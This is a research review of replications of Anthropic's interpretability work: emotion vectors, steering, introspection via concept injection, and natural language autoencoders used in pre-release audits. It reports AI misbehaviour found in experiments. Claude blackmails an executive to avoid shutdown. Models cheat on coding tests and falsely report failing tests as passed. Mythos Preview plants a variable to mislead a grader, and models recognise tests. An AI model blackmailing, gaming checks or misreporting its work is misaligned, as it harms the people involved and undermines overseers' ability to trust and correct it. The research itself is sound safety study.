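Anthropic's variance shares are approximate because one caption in its paper gives 26% and 15%, while the labels on several figures give 27% and 14%. The gap between 0.81 and 0.72 may not reflect a real difference. Hollowell resampled the 45 words and estimated 95% intervals of 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, and both of Anthropic's correlations fall inside them. A real difference could come from the models, which differ in developer, design and training, or from the different stories used in the two studies.

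Gemma's groups of emotions matched Anthropic's published groups about as well as the method allows. The adjusted Rand index measures the agreement between two groupings, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. Gemma's groups varied with the algorithm's random starting point, and the index averaged 0.69 between pairs of runs in a set of 50. Between those runs and Anthropic's groups, it averaged 0.66. The two models therefore disagreed only slightly more than repeated runs on Gemma alone. Joy, anger and fear formed the most reliable groups.

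### Why Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated

Arousal gave the closest match, 0.67 against 0.66, but Hollowell also required each axis to remain stable across different numbers of emotion words and different layers. Valence met this requirement, while arousal matched the second component only with the full word list and in the later layers. In two thirds of random 27-word subsets, arousal no longer matched the second component, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Another group had used 27 emotions on three other models and found no single component for arousal, so the number of words may explain the apparent contradiction.

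Layer depth mattered as much. The correlation was 0.47 at layer 17, −0.41 at layer 26, and positive from layer 27 onward. Gemma's third component explains 11.6% of the variance, nearly as much as the second. When two components are this close, a small change in the data can rotate both and split arousal between them. At layer 26, the best combination of the two had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings, so the information about arousal was already present, but mostly on the third component.

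The requirement is stricter than anything Anthropic claimed. Its paper describes arousal as a layer-dependent mix of the second and third components, and Claude's own arousal axis might also fail Hollowell's standard. Hollowell also set no numerical thresholds in advance. Readers can reasonably count arousal as replicated if they only want to know whether Anthropic's number recurs, but not if they want to use the second component to measure arousal in another model.

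### How much comes from the words alone

A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that does not depend on the surrounding text. Hollowell averaged the embeddings of the tokens in each story and then followed the usual steps. This baseline ignores word order and does not run the model's layers.

It still recovered much of the arrangement. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at layer 31. The variance shares were similar, and the correlation with valence was already 0.48. Only arousal was mostly missing, so Gemma's layers must contribute much more to arousal than to the rest of the arrangement.

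Stories about fear use different words from stories about joy, and averaging the embeddings of those words is enough to put fear near terror and far from delight. A human-like arrangement of emotion vectors is therefore weak evidence that a model computes anything about emotion, much as plausible SAE labels are weak evidence when a network with random weights also yields them. The baseline also makes the agreement between Claude and Gemma less impressive, because both models read stories that Claude wrote from the same prompt. Any pattern in Claude's word choice could appear in both sets of vectors. Because Claude's embeddings are private, only Anthropic can find out how much of its result the words explain.

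Hollowell also ran the vectors over ordinary documents to see where they were most active. About half of the vectors peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions did so about two-thirds of the time. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same token, a digit in a placeholder for someone's name. The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion, so the vectors are better at finding emotional passages than at identifying the words that make them emotional.

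### Repeats on smaller models

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested the arrangement on two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. They also had to reconstruct the method without Anthropic's code. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the team ran both models on both sets of stories.

The highest correlation between the first component and human valence ratings was 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma 4. Comparing these figures with Hollowell's 0.72 somewhat favors the two models, because van der Ben and colleagues report the best of all layers, while Hollowell fixed the layer beforehand. The best layers were at very different depths. In Apertus, valence was almost undetectable in the first half of the model and then rose sharply, while in Gemma 4 it peaked early. With Apertus's stories, Gemma 4's correlation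 was near zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2 by the end. A researcher using Anthropic's two-thirds rule in that case would probably have reported a failed replication.

The arousal figures depended on which model had written the stories. Neither model exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's stories, but they reached 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's. Because both models did better with Gemma's stories, the difference seems to come from the text. Anthropic's arousal figure may therefore partly reflect how Claude writes, which makes the withheld stories a more serious gap than the other missing items.

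*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) covers still smaller models, starting at 124 million parameters, and reports less success. Steering changed the emotional tone of the models' writing as intended in 37 of 40 cases, according to a separate classifier. But opposite emotions never had opposite vectors. Even "happy" and "sad" had a positive cosine similarity in every model.

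A difference in method may explain this. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, whereas Anthropic, by Hollowell's account, subtracted the average for all emotions. Suppose the average activations are (1, 2) for happy text, (−1, 2) for sad text and (0, 0) for neutral text. Subtracting the neutral average leaves the happy and sad vectors unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 3/5, or 0.6. Subtracting the average of happy and sad, (0, 2), gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are exact opposites. Under Jeong's method, every vector still contains whatever distinguishes emotional text in general from neutral text, which makes them all look alike.

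### Eight settings that erased the agreement

Jeong's next paper, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), measured how much such choices matter. For each model, Jeong calculated the similarity between every pair of 21 emotions, then computed the rank correlation between one model's 210 similarities and another's. A correlation of 1 means that both models rank the pairs in the same order. When Jeong used the same passages and settings for five model families, the correlations between families ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

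Jeong then kept the model the same and changed the method. In this part of the study, the models wrote their own stories, and Jeong compared two versions of the procedure that differed in eight settings:

- the number of prompt templates
- the number of stories for each emotion
- whether the model always chose the most likely next token
- the maximum length of a story
- whether to read the activations midway through the story or at its last token
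- the layer
- whether to use the model's chat format
- which average to subtract and whether to rescale the vectors

Other comparisons changed the general method (reading passages or writing stories) or the numerical precision.

| Difference between the two runs | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The eight settings | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.091 | 0.355 |
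| 16-bit or 8-bit precision | 0.215 | 0.527 |

Changing the eight settings produced a second emotion map of the same model that had almost nothing in common with the first. The description "we extracted emotion vectors from generated stories" would fit both. If two papers with that description report different results for two different models, the difference could come entirely from settings that neither paper mentions.

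Jeong tested only two models and changed all eight settings together, so it is unclear which settings matter. One version used a single story per emotion, and its vectors may have been too noisy to match even a second run of the same procedure, which the comparisons do not include. The paper is also unclear about one of its conditions. The main text describes one of the two runs as identical to the 8-bit run, but then the first and last rows of the table would be equal. A figure caption describes both as 16-bit runs, which fits the numbers better.

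Hollowell cites this work as a reason for using every disclosed setting. He tested the effect of numerical precision separately and found that vectors from 16-bit and 32-bit runs of Gemma 2 27B were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9999. Gemma's precision therefore does not explain the remaining differences from Claude.

### Steering and Claude's behaviour

Anthropic's claims about behaviour drew the most attention. IT Brief, a technology news site, reports that the team offered Claude pairs of possible activities and found that steering with positive emotions changed which one it preferred. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes a second test, in which Claude worked as an email assistant and learned that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude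 blackmailed the executive in 22% of cases. Amplifying the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and amplifying "calm" lowered it to zero. In a third test, Claude received programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The "desperate" vector increased cheating, and the "calm" vector reduced it.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) questions whether emotion causes the misbehaviour. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector derived from stories about desperation might instead represent having few options. Peiris points out that steering towards desperation increased cheating without making Claude's writing sound desperate, while steering away from calm increased cheating and produced visible agitation. Peiris proposes distinguishing the two explanations by applying both emotion vectors and SAE features to the same episodes of misbehaviour.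 Only Anthropic has the tools and recordings to do this for Claude.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran a close test of the cheating claim on open models. They followed Anthropic's procedure to build one vector for desperation and another for a task going badly, then used them to steer models on programming problems with contradictory tests. On one problem, Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the desperation vector reduced this to 64%, and subtracting the "going badly" vector reduced it to 39%. On another problem, adding the desperation vector raised the model's cheating rate from 41% to 83%.

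These results support the direction of Anthropic's claim, though the effect is not entirely specific to desperation. Subtracting a vector for nostalgia also reduced cheating, from 97% to 83%, while a random vector had no effect. The steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise the team measured before a model cheated, so ordinary changes in these activations probably explain only part of the cheating. In Gemma 4 31B, steering with either vector made no difference on a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work. The instructions for that task did not make clear that copying was forbidden.

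Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the "going badly" vector into a part that 53 emotion vectors could account for and a remainder that represented the state of the task. Subtracting the emotional part reduced Qwen's cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder only reduced it to 70%. This favours the emotional explanation, but Peiris could reply that the 53 emotion vectors also contain information about situations.

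Very strong steering stopped Qwen from cheating altogether, but it did so by confusing the model, which repeatedly reported in 13 of 20 runs that a failing test had passed. A cheating rate of zero is therefore reassuring only if the model still understands its situation, and outsiders cannot check this for the calm-steered Claude.

The blackmail figures are even harder to check. They come from an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released, and the public version rarely blackmails in this scenario, so Anthropic's customers cannot reproduce even the unsteered rate of 22%. Researchers who want to repeat the experiment on an open model need one that sometimes blackmails without steering, so that steering can either raise or lower the rate.

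## Introspection in Claude and a null result on Llama

Anthropic has also steered Claude to test whether it can report a change in its own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added concepts to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an "injected thought". At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Outsiders cannot steer Claude, so they have repeated the experiment on open models, with results ranging from no successes to rates not far below Claude's.

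### Injecting a concept

The main experiment has five steps.

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. The difference is the concept vector $v_c$. (Anthropic made its emotion vectors with a similar subtraction.)
3. In a new conversation, explain to the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
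4. Add a multiple of the vector to the activations $h$ at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,v_c$$

5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. It counted an answer as a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept anyway, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words. For example, when Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" in a late layer, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then changed its answer.

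Lindsey's definition of introspection has four conditions. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, the model must not infer it from its own output, and it must come from an internal representation of the state rather than just a tendency to say the word. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition. The 20% is therefore how often the model met the grading criteria, and it remains unclear whether those successes are introspection.

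### Results across Claude models

Lindsey tested 50 randomly chosen words on nine commercial Claude models. Opus 4 and 4.1 had the highest success rates, and among the other seven, more capable models were not clearly better. Opus 4.1 did best when the injection was about two thirds of the way through its layers. None of the nine models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection.

Several controls tested simpler explanations. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is "no". Random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then produced only 9 detections in 100 trials. Detection also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

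Base models often claimed to detect injections that had not happened, and none did better than chance. Lindsey concluded that post-training, which includes fine-tuning, is key to detecting injections. Among versions of Claude with different post-training intended to minimise refusals, some had many false positives and others did clearly better than chance. Lindsey leaves open whether the differences between finished models come from pretraining, post-training or both.

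The mechanism is also unresolved. Lindsey's simplest suggestion is a circuit that responds when activations are unusual for their context. Models never encounter injections in training, so such a circuit must have developed for another purpose. There may also be several mechanisms. In a separate experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident, but did so less often if Lindsey had injected the same concept beforehand. This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one that worked best in the main experiment.

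### Zero successes in 400 trials

In 2026, an independent researcher repeated the main experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, the closest available match to Opus in scale. The researcher injected two concepts, love and text in capital letters, at layer 84 of 126, using five strengths and two versions of the prompt. Each combination had 20 trials, for a total of 400. No answer met all four criteria, and none of the 80 controls produced a false detection. Llama wrote coherently at low strengths but named the concept only at high strengths, when its answers were nonsense. Tests at intermediate strengths and at layers 70, 90 and 100 also produced no successes.

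If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the rates that are compatible with the result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound for 400 trials is 0.75%, but it applies to the average over all 20 combinations, whereas Claude's 20% is for its best setting. Each combination had only 20 trials, so the bound for each is 14%. If one combination worked 14% of the time and the other 19 never did, the average would be 0.7%, which is below the pooled bound. The result is good evidence against a 20% rate in any given combination, because 20 failures in a row would have a probability of only 1.2% at that rate. At a true rate of 10%, the probability would be 12%, so the result does not rule out a weaker ability.

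Running more trials on the same two concepts would not show how Llama responds to others, and concepts can differ greatly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which detected "trees" 97% of the time and never detected "monuments". If half of all concepts were undetectable in Llama, two chosen at random would both be undetectable a quarter of the time. Neither love nor capital letters is among the 50 words used to get Claude's 20% result. Capital letters come from a demonstration that Lindsey describes as cherry-picked.

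The researcher names three weaknesses: the experiment used only two concepts, the model ran at 8-bit precision to save money, and the injection software differed from Anthropic's, which is private. The lower precision could matter because Jeong found that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit substantially changed the emotion maps of two smaller models. The software difference means that the same nominal injection strength may not have the same effect in both setups.

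### A positive result on the same model

The choice of layer was probably a bigger problem. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the experiment on the same Llama model and on Qwen3-235B. They got their best Llama results at a layer that the null replication didn't test.

| Llama 3.1 405B | Null repeat | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2 | 821 |
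| Layers | 84, then 70, 90 and 100 | Every tenth layer from 20 to 90 |
| Injection trials | 400 in the main test | 26,272 |
| Best layer | None | 30 |
| Claimed a detection there | None met all four criteria | 31.7% |
| Also named the concept | None met all four criteria | 12.9% |
| False detections in controls | 0 of 80 | 0 of 50 |

Detection was weakest at layer 70 (4.3%), and correct naming was weakest at layer 80 (0.7%). At that 0.7% rate, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time, so the two studies hardly conflict. The study with the null result used the relative depth that had worked best in Claude, but the best layer in Llama was only a quarter of the way through the model.

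The 12.9% can't be compared directly with Claude's 20%. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their rates, used only the strengths that worked reasonably well, and told their grading model to be very lenient about what counted as the right concept. But they averaged over four strengths, while Lindsey reported the best one. Their result still undermines the null replication's main conclusion, that the ability probably comes from something particular to Anthropic's post-training.

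### Competing explanations for a "yes"

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers, whatever the injected concept was, and was also Llama's most common wrong answer. When they stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt, it claimed detection about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. Models may therefore name the right concept mostly because steering pushes the word into their answers. If so, Lindsey's requirement that Claude name the concept adds little evidence of introspection.

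In their controls, steered Qwen at one setting claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it gave either of these answers. At many layers, however, the steered models were as likely to report an injection in another model as in themselves. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted the difference, where there was one, as evidence that the models had direct access to their internal states. They lost confidence in this interpretation when they found that a longer prompt lowered the rate of reported injections even when it asked the model about itself.

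*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish an injection from an unusual prompt. It added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Claude's pattern in the ordinary test, but they often classified these as injections too. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the pattern and then failed in the same way, while Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in the first place.

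*Introspection or entropy?* proposes that injection simply makes models less certain, weakening their strong initial preference for "no" as any disturbance would. The essay measures this preference as the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", where logits are the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities. A large change in this difference may barely affect sampled answers. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, raising the difference from −10 to −6 raises the probability of "yes" only from 0.005% to 0.25%, but raising it from −2 to 2 raises the probability from 12% to 88%. Lindsey's control counted answers, so it could have missed a change like the one from −10 to −6.

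Across 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, injection shifted answers to the detection question and to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" by about the same amount on average, but the difference between the two shifts varied widely by model, in both directions. When the correct answer to a factual question was "yes", injection tended to push the model towards "no", as the uncertainty explanation predicts. The essay also reports that models were no more likely to say "yes" when asked about the injected concept than about an unrelated one. This is evidence against concept-specific introspection, but it is consistent with models detecting only that something is unusual.

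There are two reasons to be cautious about the uncertainty explanation. Lederman and Mahowald tested unrelated questions on Llama 405B and Qwen3-235B and found that, at most layers, injection left the probability of "yes" relative to "no" unchanged or lowered it. The essay's experiments also kept steering the models while they answered, so the concept could affect the answer directly. One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) raised this objection in a comment on the essay.

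Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had avoided the leak by steering Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the fixed text of a conversation's first turn, then turning the steering off before asking the question. The average probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. Answers to some misleading factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted by up to 26 percentage points, so uncertainty may still explain part of the effect.

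*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice of location. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or nowhere, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so they did not need a grading model. Average accuracy on injected trials was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. A general tendency to say "yes" cannot explain these results. However, the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well, so the figures describe favourable cases.

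### Hidden signals and the effect of post-training

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that a model can contain evidence of an injection that does not show in its answers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, this evidence was strong a few layers before the output and faded in the last two or three. Whether it reached the answer depended on the prompt, and the effect of the prompt varied between models. The explanatory document lowered accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%, but Qwen2.5-72B, which almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' tests, reached 89% with it. A null result with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

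Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B using transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing is injected. Many thousands of features in earlier layers respond to injections and suppress the gates. When the team reset the top gate features to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. At a lower injection strength, removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

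The gating pattern was much weaker in the base version of Gemma. To find out which stage of training creates the ability, the team tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, OLMo reported an injection 11.5 percentage points more often when there was none than when there was one. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After DPO, the detection rate exceeded the false positive rate by 9.8 points. When the team ran DPO themselves, this gap was 14.4 points with the correct preferences and almost zero with shuffled ones.

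This is the best evidence so far that post-training produces the ability, but it suggests that the cause is a common technique rather than anything unique to Anthropic. Claude's post-training could still explain why Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than other Claude models. Outsiders cannot test this because Anthropic has not released the data, objectives or intermediate checkpoints. Lindsey compared finished models with base models, which does not separate the effects of the stages between them.

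### Tests that need Claude's weights

Customers can rerun only the control trials, by asking Claude about injected thoughts when there are none. Singh and colleagues note that they could not replicate Lindsey's study directly because they lacked access to the model. Researchers would also need access to Claude's activations to run the tests that would best distinguish between the explanations: comparing injections with manipulated prompts, asking about the wrong concept, and switching steering off before Claude answers.

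Anthropic could run all three on Claude, or let outside reviewers with private access run them. If Claude reliably distinguished injections from manipulated prompts, which Llama and Qwen could not do, that would be evidence of a difference between the models. If it did not, general sensitivity to unusual states would explain the Claude results as well.

### How well one model explains another

Until then, the case for applying the open-model findings to Claude depends on how similar the models are. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured a basic form of similarity between eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used passages with true-or-false questions. For each question $x$, they calculated a model's preference from the probabilities of its possible answers,

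$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$$

and then deleted one sentence at a time. The change in $\ell$ shows how much the answer depended on that sentence.

Two models can give the same answer with equal confidence but rely on different sentences. Suppose both answer "true" with $\ell = 3$. In one model, deleting the first sentence lowers $\ell$ to 0 and deleting the second has no effect. In the other model, the effects are reversed.

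The team compared pairs of models by squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's. Across all pairs, the median was 0.72 for answers and 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences. Between open and closed models, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. Measurement noise explains little of the disagreement on deletion effects, since repeated measurements showed that noise alone would still allow a squared correlation of at least 0.91.

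However, much of the agreement on answers comes from both models often getting the question right. The two medians were 0.50 and 0.43 for questions whose correct answer was "true", and 0.41 and 0.43 for those whose correct answer was "false". When the team kept only questions that both models answered correctly, the models agreed more on reasons than on degrees of confidence. The data therefore show only that agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on reasons, not that reasons always transfer worse than answers.

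Open models distributed their attention over the text in nearly the same way, with a median similarity of 0.90, but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in which sentences mattered to another. Stand-in models worked best when a single sentence strongly supported the answer. In the third of cases where that support was strongest, Qwen 2.5 14B identified the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest.

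Chlenski and colleagues could not include Claude because its service does not reveal the probabilities of its answers. Outsiders therefore cannot use this method to measure how well Llama or Qwen stands in for Claude, even on true-or-false questions. The method tests which parts of the input matter, and the team cautions that it may not suit claims about circuits. A high score would not show that two models detect injections in the same way.

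## Reading Claude's activations in pre-release audits

Lindsey asked Claude to report on its own activations. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), that trains a second copy of Claude to describe them in English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short English text. Before publishing the method, Anthropic used it in pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

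### From an activation to a text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

1. Researchers run the original model on a text, record its activations $h$ at one token and one layer, and scale them to length 1.
2. The first copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which $h$ takes the place of one word's embedding. It writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
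3. The second copy, the activation reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$, without seeing $h$ or the original text, and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the error cannot pass back through separate words. Reinforcement learning makes explanations that lead to small errors more likely. For example, if $h$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor turns one explanation into (0.8, 0.6) and another into (1, 0), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.80. Training therefore favours the first explanation, whether or not it is true.

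Nothing in this objective keeps the explanations readable either. When the team started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and fine-tuned both copies on its summaries. After this warm start, the two copies explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to between 60% and 80%. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

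### Findings from the audits

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, suggesting that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The team suspected faulty training data and found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had been left in the original language. This strongly supports the explanations because the training data exist independently of the NLA.

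In another test, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and attribution graphs supported this.

During training, Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a variable declaring that it had used none. The explanations of its activations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing like that. To study such reasoning, the team gave Opus 4.6 a toy task in which the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number. The team then edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered Opus with the difference between the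 outputs. Opus gave odd numbers more often. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, even the unsteered behaviour "appears non-replicable on the public API". It depends on small details of the prompt and sampling.

The team also used this editing method to revisit the rhyme about the starving rabbit. At the line break, the explanations for Opus 4.6 mentioned "rabbit". When the team changed this to "mouse" and steered only at the line break, the couplet ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This extends Anthropic's claim about planning at the line break to a second Claude model, but Jacopin found no such effect in small open models. Replacing the activation outright did not change Opus's rhyme, though it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer used in the original study.

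### Evidence that Claude recognises tests

The audits' broadest finding concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The team picked 50 random tokens from each response and generated an explanation for each token. They counted the response as showing evaluation awareness if a grading model found signs of it in any of the 50 explanations.

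Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often Claude's activations suggested that it suspected a test. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never wrote that it suspected one. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations. Ten of 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test.

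These rates depend heavily on the rule of counting any one of 50 explanations. If each explanation independently had a probability $p$ of triggering the grader, the rate for whole responses would be

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

This reaches 26% when $p$ is only 0.6%, so a few mistaken explanations per thousand could produce a rate that high. The low rate in ordinary conversations is evidence against this, unless the NLA makes more mistakes on text that resembles a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only for comparisons. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than Claude openly stated it.

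Nobody can observe what Claude believes, so the team checked whether the rate moved in the expected direction when they changed the conditions. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise. Steering towards a representation of being tested raised the rate in six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. However, the team added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have been describing the added vector rather than a change in what the model believed.

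Anthropic reports that the explanations often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text, and that training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recur at neighbouring tokens. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it might also infer things that the activation does not contain. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the explanations for themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

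### What outsiders can run

Anthropic released its training code and trained NLAs for several open models, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration. The paper includes the prompts for the warm start and for both halves of the NLA. Anthropic has not released the Claude NLAs, the activations behind the safety findings, or the audited transcripts, except for selected excerpts. Outsiders can therefore study the method in detail, but they cannot generate new explanations of activations from Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

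The released tools also differ from the private ones in their training text. For the open models, half of the activations used in reinforcement learning came from chats, while about 95% of the text for Claude's NLAs resembled pretraining data. Training also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors for Gemma 3 27B, or 576 processor-hours.

An independent researcher ran the public NLAs on held-out text and found that their reconstructions explained 71.2% of the variance in the activations, within the range Anthropic reported. The same researcher then trained an NLA on another open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and found that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations had no support in the input text. Reinforcement learning had raised the variance explained from 18.5% to 41.3%, but a panel of ten model judges preferred the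 explanations written after this training 54.5% of the time, barely more than chance.

The false details gave the reconstructor some useful information. When the researcher replaced the names, numbers and quotations in the public NLAs' explanations with others of the same type, the variance explained fell by 0.394, compared with 0.103 for replacing the descriptions of topic and style. A wrong name can still help the reconstructor if it tends to appear with similar activations.

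Adding a reward for names and numbers that occur in the input raised their share in the Qwen explanations from 12% to 42% without harming reconstruction. Explanations can therefore be accurate about the text and still allow good reconstruction. But this reward checks only for matching strings, so it cannot improve the accuracy of claims about the model's reasoning.

### Starting from false guesses

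Another team tested how much the explanations depend on the warm start. Using Anthropic's code, they trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. They warm-started one with Claude's ordinary guesses about what a model might be thinking, and the other with guesses Claude had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the statements in the finished explanations were plausible, meaning true of the text.

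| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. The ordinary NLA's explanations also became less accurate as its reconstruction improved.

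Reinforcement learning removed some kinds of false content. When the team added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, it disappeared within the first 12% of training. A fixed sentence takes up space without giving the reconstructor any information about a particular activation, but false statements that vary with the text can still carry information.

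Even the false guesses usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the passage, reached 0.67. The experiment also used a small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. Of its claims, 64% of those about themes were judged plausible, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Yet it explains less of the variance (0.61) than the small NLA with the ordinary start. These results don't show that Claude's explanations are as unreliable as Qwen's, but outsiders cannot use the variance explained to rule that out.

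### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the training objective. Suppose an explanation lists apologetic words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and gives the state's purpose as making bad news sound gentler. The reconstructor may need only the list to reconstruct the state. If so, the stated purpose could be false or missing without affecting the score. Researchers could test the stated purpose by suppressing the state, which should change the model's tone if the state does soften bad news.

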